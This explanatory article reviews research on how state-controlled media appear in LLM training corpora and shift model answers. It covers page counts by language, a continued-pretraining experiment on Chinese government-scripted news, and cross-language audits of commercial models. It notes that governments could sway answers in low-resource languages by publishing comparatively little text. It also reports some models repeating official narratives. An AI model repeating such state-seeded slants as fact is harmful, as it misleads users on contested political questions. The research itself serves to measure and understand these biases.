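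Memorisation is good evidence that a model trained on a particular wording, but it doesn't show which page the wording came from or how much similar text the training data contained. Failure to reproduce a wording is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, since models memorise little of their training data. And a model that can complete a slogan may still generate criticism of the Party when asked about it.

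### State outlets in English web pages

Li and colleagues compiled 1,183 web addresses of state outlets and extracted every page from those sites in two collections that other researchers had filtered from Common Crawl. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens of English from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to mid-2024. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million pages from 136 countries in 114 languages.

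The list of outlets and their labels came from State Media Monitor, a database run by the Media and Journalism Research Center. State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026) explains that its researchers place each outlet in one of seven categories based on whether the state provides most of its money, whether the state owns it or chooses who runs it, and whether the state influences what it reports. Li and colleagues reduced these categories to two based on the last question, so they count an outlet as controlled if the government controls its editorial line, regardless of who funds it.

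Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed about the same, which raised the controlled share from roughly 40% to 60%. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

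The percentages can give the impression that controlled outlets flooded the English web over these 12 years. Page counts suggest otherwise. The first crawl in the collection has 215 million English pages, of which about 0.36% are state media. The last has 197 million, of which about 0.19% are. Multiplying these out gives the following approximate numbers:

| | First crawl (2013) | Last crawl (2025) |
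|---|---|---|
| Pages from controlled outlets | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Pages from independent outlets | 470,000 | 20,000 |

Controlled outlets had only slightly more pages at the end than at the start, while independent outlets had almost disappeared. State media as a whole peaked at 0.6% of English pages in early 2017.

Li and colleagues think the disappearance happened because publishers opted out of crawling. To opt out, a publisher names a crawler in a file on its site, called robots.txt, and lists the pages it should not copy. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler obeys these files. Many news organisations have blocked crawlers because they object to AI companies using their work without payment, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued.

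A paywall has a similar effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that state-owned outlets don't need one because they are under less financial pressure than commercial newspapers and their governments want people to read them.

The effect of opting out on a model depends on which crawls its developer used. Blocking a crawler in 2024 does not remove copies from earlier crawls, so a model trained on all of FineWeb still learns from years of BBC articles. Many articles also appear in FineWeb more than once, because FineWeb's creators removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The 79 million English pages in WorldStateMedia come from 21 million distinct addresses, an average of nearly four copies per address.

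WorldStateMedia also leaves out private news organisations, which dominate the news in countries such as the United States. Li and colleagues say state media's share of news pages would be a more suitable measure than its share of all pages, but they did not calculate it.

### How labels affect the trend

Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to all its pages, whatever their date. This matters most for the United States. The US Agency for Global Media is the federal agency behind Voice of America and several other broadcasters for foreign audiences. According to State Media Monitor (2025), the Trump administration brought the agency under its direct control in early 2025, and funding freezes and management purges left most of its broadcasters dormant. The database changed the agency's label from independent to state-controlled.

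As a result, WorldStateMedia counts a 2015 Voice of America report as controlled, although the database had classed the agency as independent as recently as 2024. The relabelled broadcasters account for about 9 million of the 15.7 million American pages in English, more than Russia's 8.3 million. The largest source of "controlled" English text in the dataset is therefore American, and most of that text predates the change that led to the label.

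When Li and colleagues used labels from 2022 instead, the controlled share still rose, from 33% to 82%, but the choice of labels changes the 2025 share by 11 percentage points. Even the new label may be too broad. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) now applies it to the federal broadcasters, and notes that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which the agency funds through grants, need separate assessments.

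Labels in other countries have changed since. In its 2026 edition, State Media Monitor removed nine Hungarian outlets after a change of government in April and moved Spain's national broadcaster, RTVE, into the independent group. Hungary and Spain each contribute over a million pages in languages other than English, so repeating the count with the new labels would give quite different results for both. Xinhua also moved to a different category because researchers could not show that the state provides most of its funding. It still counts as controlled because the state still controls its editorial line.

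### Languages with little other text

State media make up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages. The table below shows some of Li and colleagues' results. In some rows, some of the state media pages come from unlabeled outlets, so the pages that are not controlled are not all independent.

| Language | All pages | From state media | Controlled share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
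| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Russian has far more state media pages than any other language in the table, but they are a small part of a very large body of text. In Uyghur, about 30,000 state media pages make up nearly a fifth of the total. A government that wanted to influence a model's answers in a language with as little text as Uyghur would need to publish relatively little.

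A language can have a high share of state media in its web data without a high degree of state control over that media. The shares for Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), Māori and Scottish Gaelic are high because of independent public broadcasting. In Hausa, a West African language, 97% of the state media pages come from independent outlets.

The Uyghur figure is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues do not report which countries' outlets published the pages. Chinese state outlets publish in Uyghur, but so did Radio Free Asia, which reported extensively on the detention of Uyghurs. Its pages would also count as controlled under the 2025 labels. The 17.8% may therefore combine the Chinese government's account with reporting that contradicts it, and a model would learn very different things from the two.

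### Why the two counts for Chinese differ

Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% to state-coordinated text. The gap is wider than it looks, because many of the pages in the 0.2% are not from mainland China. About a quarter come from independent outlets, and controlled outlets in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong also publish in Chinese. Mainland China's state outlets have only 419,000 non-English pages in WorldStateMedia, which would be less than 0.07% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 even if all of them were in Chinese.

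The main reason for the gap is that official text spreads well beyond official sites. Waight and colleagues checked the web addresses of their matched documents against Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 mainland news sites, and found that only 12.2% came from any of them. The ten sites with the most matches included those of Xinhua and the central government, but also those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and an online fiction library. If a company posts a leader's speech on its news page, for example, Li and colleagues' method would not count it.

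The lists of sites also differ. Li and colleagues looked for outlets in an international database, which treats a large media group as one entry. They did not count government office websites, since these are not news media, but government and court sites alone supply about 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. This figure nearly equals the share of matched documents by coincidence, as most matched documents are on other sites. The two collections also went through different filters, so their totals would not agree exactly even with the same method.

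Waight and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it counts pages that only share official phrases or quote a speech to criticise it. Their text count is more useful for finding out what wording a model will learn, while the address count better shows which outlets a crawler can reach.

### Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea

Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, to show how state outlets differ in what they report. They included only state-controlled outlets on both sides. The Ukrainian articles come from the national news agency, Ukrinform, and two official newspapers. They used language models to break 269,001 articles on all subjects into short factual statements that make sense on their own, then grouped the statements by topic.

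The English-language articles describe the same events in incompatible ways:

| Subject | Russian outlets | Ukrainian outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control in 2014 | Crimea "rejoined Russia" | Russia "annexed" Crimea |
| Referendum in March 2014 | High turnout and 96–97% support | A vote held under pressure from the Russian military |
| Bridge across the Kerch Strait | Technical details and construction milestones | A link to illegally annexed territory |
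| Naval clash near the bridge, November 2018 | Ukrainian vessels crossed Russia's border illegally | Russian ships fired on and seized Ukrainian vessels |
| The Mejlis, which represents the Crimean Tatars | An organisation accused of extremism and banned | Legitimate representatives of a people under occupation |

Much of the difference is in what each side leaves out. In the sample statements on the 2018 clash, the Russian outlets report that over 20 Ukrainian sailors were "restrained" when Russia arrested the vessels, and only the Ukrainian outlets mention gunfire. A model that learned only from the Russian articles could describe the bridge and its construction milestones accurately without ever mentioning that most countries regard the land at one end of it as Ukrainian.

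The outlets also choose different subjects. In Russian and Ukrainian, where the two sides' coverage is closer in volume, Russian outlets supply 96% of the statements about the bridge. Ukrainian outlets supply 68% of the statements about the Mejlis and 65% of those about Ukraine's closure of the canal that carried water to Crimea.

Language models did most of this analysis, which is a reason for some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sides' statements without being told which country each set came from, but words such as "annexed" would have made it easy to guess. A second method gave similar results. Li and colleagues used a program to identify which country's outlet had published an English article through a series of yes-or-no questions, each selected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. For 94% of the articles, one of the questions was whether the text described Crimea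 as part of Russia.

The Russian outlets have about 216,000 English articles on all subjects, and the Ukrainian ones have about 4,000. Most of the Russian articles come from RT, TASS and Sputnik, which publish in English for readers abroad. On most Crimean topics, Russian outlets supply 95% to 99% of the statements. A model trained on English text won't necessarily learn the Russian version, because private newspapers, independent broadcasters and Wikipedia also cover Crimea, and state media are a tiny part of the English web. The imbalance may matter more when a chatbot searches for articles while it answers, since a few pages can then determine what it writes. Li and colleagues tested that case separately.

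## Training an open model on government-scripted news

State text in a corpus, or in a model's memory, does not necessarily change the model's answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Ideally they would train many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Waight and colleagues judged that too expensive, so they continued pretraining a finished model on Chinese text they had selected.

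The model was Llama 2 13b, which has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its developer, Meta, lets others download and retrain it. It is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor but still produces coherent text. Its original training data contained very little Chinese text, and so almost certainly little or no Chinese state media.

### Three sets of Chinese text

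Waight and colleagues trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of documents. Two of the sets came from a sample of about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. In earlier work, the researchers had classified 5.6% of these articles as government-scripted. They trained the first copy on scripted articles and the second on non-scripted articles from the same state-controlled press.

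The researchers paired each scripted article with a non-scripted one of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad subject, such as local politics or business and finance. They dropped the 13% of scripted articles that had no suitable match, which left 41,517 articles in each set. They trained the third copy on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, after removing any page whose wording overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated media.

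They also kept a comparison model with no added Chinese pretraining. Each comparison with the scripted-news model tests something different:

| Compared with | What both models have in common | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-scripted news model | Chinese newspaper text of the same years, lengths and broad subjects | The government's wording and choice of stories |
| CulturaX model | Chinese text of similar length | News style, political subjects and state control together |
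| Comparison model | The original Llama 2 and the later instruction training | Any effect of the added text, including better Chinese |

The non-scripted set is the most informative control, but it has two weaknesses. The subjects used for pairing are broad, so an article about a Party congress could be paired with one about a town council's budget. Censors also restrict the non-scripted articles, so the comparison shows only what scripting adds to a press that the state already controls. The CulturaX pages also reflect state influence, because removing copied wording doesn't restore what censors deleted.

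The experiment also leaves out much of the repetition that makes scripted news so common on the web, because the researchers removed duplicate articles before training. They only added text, so they did not test what happens when a government removes it.

### From articles to scored answers

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples, in 1,000 steps of 64. They saved a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after every 6,400 examples. They arranged the two news sets in the same order of subject, year and length, so the two models had trained on comparable articles at each checkpoint.

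Waight and colleagues sometimes call these 64,000 examples "documents", but each news set has only 41,517 articles, so some examples must have been parts of articles or repeats. Each example could hold at most 512 tokens, so the whole run used fewer than 33 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in ordinary pretraining.

To save computing power, the researchers used a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary training adjusts every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and learns a correction, the product of two much smaller matrices:

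*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. The researchers used a rank of 32, so *B* has 5,000 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they contain 320,000 numbers, about 1.3% as many as *W*. The correction can change every entry in *W*, but only in a limited range of patterns.

The researchers trained every checkpoint and the comparison model on the same 6,706 pairs of instructions and responses, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions. Since this step was the same for every model, it cannot by itself explain why their answers differed.

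They then asked each model 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to China, one from a further-trained model and one from the comparison model. The code of the project's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, indicates that the researchers randomised the order of the two answers, which matters because a model judge may prefer whichever comes first.

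### What an 80% win rate means

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer than the comparison model to almost 80% of the questions in Chinese. Waight and colleagues call this percentage the "win rate over base model", although the comparison model had been through instruction training.

A win rate is the share of questions on which one model's answer is more favourable to the government than the other's. Two equally favourable models would each win about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. A win rate of 80% means that the scripted-news model won on about 115 of the 144 questions. It doesn't mean that 80% of its answers praised the government, or that the model became 80% more favourable.

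The win rate also doesn't measure how far the answers moved. Suppose a judge scored favourability from 0 to 100 and gave the comparison model 50 on every question. A model that always scored 51 would have a win rate of 100%, with an average shift of one point. A model that scored 90 on 60% of the questions and 49 on the rest would have a win rate of only 60%, but an average shift of 23.6 points. For the same reason, the answers can keep changing after the win rate stops rising.

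Waight and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive about China or not. A slight change of tone would often win a comparison but would less often turn a critical answer into a positive one. Scripted news still raised the share of positive answers, and by more than the other two sets did.

Many of the 144 questions are also near-repeats. Separate questions ask whether China is an "autocracy", an "autocratic country" and an "autocratic regime", and others ask the same nine things about each of several leaders. If the questions were unrelated, the margin of error on an 80% win rate would be about seven percentage points either way, but the repetition probably makes it wider.

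### How the three sets compared

All three training sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China than the comparison model's, and scripted news had the largest effect. The CulturaX result suggests that some of the shift comes from learning more Chinese, or from views common on the Chinese web, rather than from scripts. The judge might also favour a model that writes better Chinese. But all three sets taught the model Chinese, so better Chinese alone doesn't explain why scripted news had a stronger effect than non-scripted news on similar subjects.

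The researchers also asked the models about the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia and North Korea. The effects were much smaller for these countries, so the added text had not simply made the model more complimentary about governments in general.

When asked in Chinese "Is China an autocracy?", the models gave these answers, summarised here from Waight and colleagues' translations:

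| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| CulturaX | Yes, under a government led by the Communist Party |
| Non-scripted news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

The last answer clearly follows the official narrative. It rejects the criticism and repeats the Party's own description of the system, without refusing the question.

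In a second example, the models were asked whether local elections in China were fair and just. The comparison model answered that they were "to a certain extent". The scripted-news model's answer was that they were, and it praised the government for punishing misconduct. The non-scripted-news model's answer mentioned problems, including that candidates need government approval. The CulturaX model's answer, like the scripted-news model's, expressed no reservations, and it described the electoral system as "multi-party". On this question ordinary web text produced a more favourable answer than non-scripted state-controlled news, so the overall ranking of the three sets doesn't hold for every question.

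### Spillover into other languages

Waight and colleagues also asked the scripted-news model the China questions in seven other languages or scripts. The effect was strongest in the simplified Chinese it had trained on, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. It was weaker in Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish. English answers also became somewhat more favourable to China.

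The researchers attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, and the word for "government" is written 政府 in both languages. When training changes how the model handles those tokens in Chinese, it can also change its answers in Japanese. Vietnamese has many words of Chinese origin but writes them in the Latin alphabet, so its weaker effect is better explained by shared tokens than by shared vocabulary. Shared tokens can't easily explain the change in English, though, so the model must also have learned something that carries over between writing systems.

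This spillover makes it harder to detect the influence of state text in the training corpus by comparing a model's answers across languages. If Chinese state text also affects the model's English answers, comparing them with its Chinese answers will miss any slant they share. A Japanese user could also receive a slant that no Japanese publisher or government put into the corpus.

### How well the experiment represents real training

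The experiment gives good evidence that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models.

One reason is that Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles after all its other pretraining text, and later examples tend to influence a model more because they can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call an extreme form of this "catastrophic forgetting". In Good Authority, Waight and colleagues advise caution for this reason. Commercial developers don't publish when state media appears in their models' training, but they are unlikely to put it all at the end.

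The scripted news was also unrealistically concentrated. Every document added in the scripted-news run was scripted, whereas only 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX documents matched state-coordinated text. The experiment varied the amount of scripted news but never mixed it with other Chinese text. A model trained on a few scripted articles among many forum posts, novels and Taiwanese newspapers might change much less. Repetition of scripted text on the real web could make the effect larger. Nobody can convert the experiment's win rate into an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude without knowing what commercial developers train on.

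The researchers repeated the experiment with several changes:

- **A smaller LoRA correction.** Reducing the rank from 32 to 8 left the main results and the spillover largely unchanged. Both settings restrict what the model can learn, however, so this does not show what would happen if training adjusted every parameter.
- **A different model.** Llama 3.1 8b, a newer model from Meta, also became more favourable to China after training on scripted news, with spillover into other languages. The result is therefore not peculiar to Llama 2, though both models are small and come from the same company.
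- **Chinese instruction training.** When the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the effect of all three sets became smaller.

The Chinese instruction result matters most for commercial chatbots, which usually go through far more post-training than these models did, and in many languages. The instructions reduced the difference between the models even though they were not designed to correct a political slant. This may be because they gave every model the same additional Chinese text to learn from. Post-training in a user's language may therefore weaken a slant from the corpus even when the developer isn't aware of it.

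The scoring is another weak point, because GPT-4o has memorised phrases from Chinese state media and may be biased in what it rates as favourable. In their later audit of commercial models, Waight and colleagues checked a model judge against human ratings and found that correcting for its errors barely changed the results. That check did not cover this experiment, in which the answers came from smaller and less capable models. Rating answers one at a time doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o produced those ratings too. But a bias in the judge could explain the main finding only if it favoured the model trained on scripted news over the one trained on non-scripted news.

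### Experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a similar design on American politics in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six sets of text. News outlets and the discussion site Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning set. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

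The models generally shifted toward the politics of their training text. Left-leaning Reddit posts produced RoBERTa's largest reported shift, from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller, and news text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 and its economic score by 0.90. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes. The test is a rough measure, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticism of its vague statements and Western focus.

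These small shifts are compatible with Waight and colleagues' high win rate, because a small but consistent shift can win most comparisons. The models' earlier training may also matter. Feng and colleagues suggest that a bias from pretraining is hard to alter. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had been trained on a lot of English before the partisan text, whereas Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before the scripted news. Waight and colleagues similarly expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little other training data and few speakers elsewhere. They did not repeat the experiment in a smaller language, such as Turkmen.

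*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on political text affects a model's conversations. The researchers trained copies of two Chinese open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sets covered the same 52,304 articles. The trained models then debated simulated users with left-wing or right-wing profiles, and other models judged whether the trained models accepted the users' arguments.

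After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, after adjusting for other differences. After training on Grokipedia, the gap was −1.2 points. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. These figures measure the size of the change, which a win rate does not, but only for this one behaviour. The text came from a company and volunteers, so the experiment is not direct evidence about governments. It shows that rewriting an encyclopedia can affect which arguments a model accepts, a possibility that the comparison of Russian Wikipedia with Ruwiki raised but did not test.

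All three experiments added political text to models after their original pretraining, which gave that text the advantage of coming last. Training small models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their share of scripted news would remove this advantage and show whether a share of one or two per cent is enough to change the models' answers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers about the war in Ukraine varied with the language of the question, and it likewise calls for tests that change the training text and measure the effect.

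## The same political question in two languages

Outside researchers can't retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models on a different corpus, so they can't repeat the scripted-news experiment on them. They can, however, ask one model the same question in two languages, which keeps the developer and the model constant. A model draws most on text in the language of the question, so if its Chinese answer is more favourable to China's government than its English answer, that may reflect a difference between the Chinese and English text it learned from.

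Asking a model the same political question in Chinese and English compares the two corpora only roughly, because the languages differ in more than state influence. The method measures only the difference between the two answers, so it misses any slant from the Chinese text that also appears in the English answer.

### Blind comparisons of Chinese and English answers

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. For example, they asked whether a leader was a dictator and whether a parliament was a "rubber stamp", and had the model complete the sentence "My opinion on China is". Seventy questions were about China and 191 were about other countries, such as the United States, Germany, Russia and North Korea.

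Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers and chose the one that reflected more positively on its subject. All were fluent in Chinese and had either studied Chinese politics or grown up in China. To hide which answer came from which question, the researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants read both in the same language.

On questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time. On the other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so answers in Chinese were not more complimentary about everything. But the 52.8% is an average of very different results. On some questions about other countries most assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer, and on others most chose the English-prompted one, so the language of the question seems to have affected those answers too.

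To test more models, the researchers used model judges and a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. The judges chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China in most cases:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was wider for the more capable model from each company. On questions about Russia and North Korea, the judges chose the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. They had no clear preference on questions about the United States and the United Kingdom. Chinese state media also defend other authoritarian governments, which could explain the results for Russia and North Korea.

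### Errors from translation and from the judge

A clumsy translation might make an answer sound less favourable than it was, so Waight and colleagues had the model judges compare each pair twice, once with both answers in English and once with both in Chinese. Suppose the Chinese-prompted answer would win 75% of the time if translation had no effect, and that translating an answer lowers its win rate by ten percentage points. In the English comparison, the Chinese-prompted answer is the translated one and wins 65% of the time. In the Chinese comparison, the English-prompted answer is the translated one, so the Chinese-prompted answer wins 85% of the time. Averaging the two results gives 75%, which is the win rate without the translation effect.

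Averaging doesn't correct for differences between the two versions of a question. In one case, the English question is whether a leader did more good than harm, while the Chinese version is whether the leader's merits outweigh his faults. The Chinese wording resembles the Party's official verdict on Mao, that his merits came first and his mistakes second. A model might repeat that verdict because of the wording, and might give a different answer if the Chinese were more neutral. Since the gap appears across many kinds of question, a few such cases are unlikely to explain all of it.

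The model judges could also have introduced errors. GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's models, including its own, and Claude 3 Opus did the same for Anthropic's. To measure the judges' mistakes, three research assistants labelled a random sample of the pairs, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. In simplified form, if a judge chose the Chinese-prompted answer in 80% of the sample and the assistants chose it in 76%, the researchers would subtract four points from the judge's overall result. In practice, the corrections made little difference. The nine assistants had also found a gap in GPT-3.5's answers without a model judge.

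### Questions from real users

Researchers wrote the questions for these audits, and few people ask a chatbot whether a parliament is a rubber stamp. Waight and colleagues therefore examined WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. They estimate that 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations begin with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, 46 were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and 29 were for information or an opinion.

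The researchers took 822 WildChat requests that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. They put each to the same four models in the original Chinese and in English translation. All four gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

This makes the slant more likely to reach ordinary users, including students who ask for an essay without asking for the model's opinion. But some users write in official language. For example, one WildChat user asked for the significance of advancing the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation through "Chinese-style modernization". In Chinese, that wording closely matches thousands of official documents, far more than its English translation does, and a model may continue in the same style. In such requests, the user's own wording may widen the gap between the Chinese and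 English answers.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should appear in other countries with controlled media and not in countries with a free press. Waight and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 37 countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that one government's media policy could affect a large part of the text in that language. The list includes Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland, but no country whose main language is Arabic, Spanish or Russian. They also left out languages that GPT-4o handled poorly. They identified these by translating questions into each language and back and checking how much the meaning changed.

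They asked the same four models about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the national language. A country's score was the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found the national-language answer more favourable to the country, so 50% meant no difference. They compared these scores with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders rates countries from 0 to 100.

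The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers tended to favour the country in its own language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were sometimes less favourable in the national language. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets in free countries attract readers with negative news. Part of the overall pattern may therefore come from criticism in free countries rather than praise in controlled ones.

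The researchers ran several checks on this result:

- **Questions about other countries.** A model might be blander or more polite in languages it knows less well. To test for this, the researchers asked 30 questions in each language about the United States and China. They generally found no relationship with press freedom, so the effect was mostly specific to the speakers' own country. However, the languages of less free countries did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China than English did.
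- **Other comparison languages.** The pattern could have come from the English answers, if English text is kinder to free countries and harsher on unfree ones. The researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese for 30% of the questions. The pattern remained in every case except one, Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.
- **Other measures of freedom.** Five measures of censorship, propaganda and media freedom from V-Dem, a research project on democracy, gave similar results. The relationship was weaker for a government's technical ability to censor. Some countries, such as Haiti, have little of that ability but still have limited media freedom.
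- **Another judge.** When GPT-4o judged the Claude models' answers in place of Claude 3 Opus, the results barely changed.

The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to judge politicians. Their choice of leaders may also have contributed. They took the names from GPT-4o, using two leaders from the government and two from the opposition where it could supply them. A controlled press has little reason to praise the opposition, so results for the two groups could partly cancel out.

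These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is a measurement artifact, but they can't show that press freedom causes it. The six countries in the freest category (Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania) are all Nordic or Baltic, and they also differ in wealth, religion and history from the six in the least free category (India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan). The V-Dem measures don't help separate these factors from press freedom because they measure much the same thing as the index. The least free countries also differ from one another. India has a large private press, so whatever makes Hindi answers more or less favourable probably differs from what influences Turkmen answers.

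### Repeating the audits on newer models

The paper's four models were out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the audits on nine models that were current that spring, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. According to the companion page *Model Audit*, all nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from different developers judged most of the answers.

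Good Authority presents the cross-country audit's results for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time. As with the older models, the answers in a country's own language were more favourable to those in power where the media were less free. This version covers 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the researchers plotted China only as a reference point and took its score from the separate Chinese and English audit.

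The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones because the audits handle refusals differently. The original audits sent refusals to the judge, and a refusal usually lost to a full answer. If a model refused more often in English, this alone could make its Chinese answers look more favourable. The new audits exclude any question the model refused in either language. This fixes the problem but also drops a third of the cross-country questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and those may well be the most sensitive.

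DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a model can have a strong slant even when its answers differ little between languages. Its Chinese-prompted answers about China were more favourable than its English-prompted answers in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese Communist Party's own term.

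To compare the models with one another, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. They treated each model in each language as a separate player, which gave 18 players, and had judges decide which of two answers was more favourable. The method gives each player a strength *s* and chooses the strengths that best fit the results, on the assumption that

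probability that *i* beats *j* = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

A player with three times another's strength should therefore win three matches out of four. In *Cross-Model Audit*, some matches compared different models' answers in the same language and others compared one model's Chinese and English answers, so all 18 strengths are on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model, so by the formula it would beat an average player about 98% of the time.

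### Separating the language from the developer

An audit of models from several countries can show how much of a slant depends on the language and how much on the developer. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden, in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. A user might well ask for such a description, and the request doesn't reveal that the researchers are interested in opinions.

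The language and the developer's region both affected the models' answers, usually in similar ways. In Chinese, models were more positive about people who had supported the Chinese state and more negative about its critics. In Russian, they were more critical of the West. Models from China and Russia differed from Western models in much the same ways. Buyl and colleagues found the largest contrast when they combined language and region. American models in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

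Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the difference could arise because a model rates the same words more favourably in one language than in another. The study also does not isolate the influence of governments. Answers in English, French and Spanish resembled one another, and all three were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and the environment. That probably reflects broad differences in what people write in each language.

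Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured the two effects on the same set of questions. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They worded each issue in three ways and inserted each version into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss. They gave each of four models these requests in two languages, for a total of 36,000 requests per model. They used a language model, which they had checked against 500 human-labelled answers, to classify the texts by stance. The table shows the percentage of texts that discussed only the positive side of an issue.

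| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

All four models wrote more one-sidedly positive texts about China in Chinese. They also did this for American issues, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. The increase on American issues was about half as large as the increase on Chinese issues for the two American models, and about a quarter as large for the two Chinese models.

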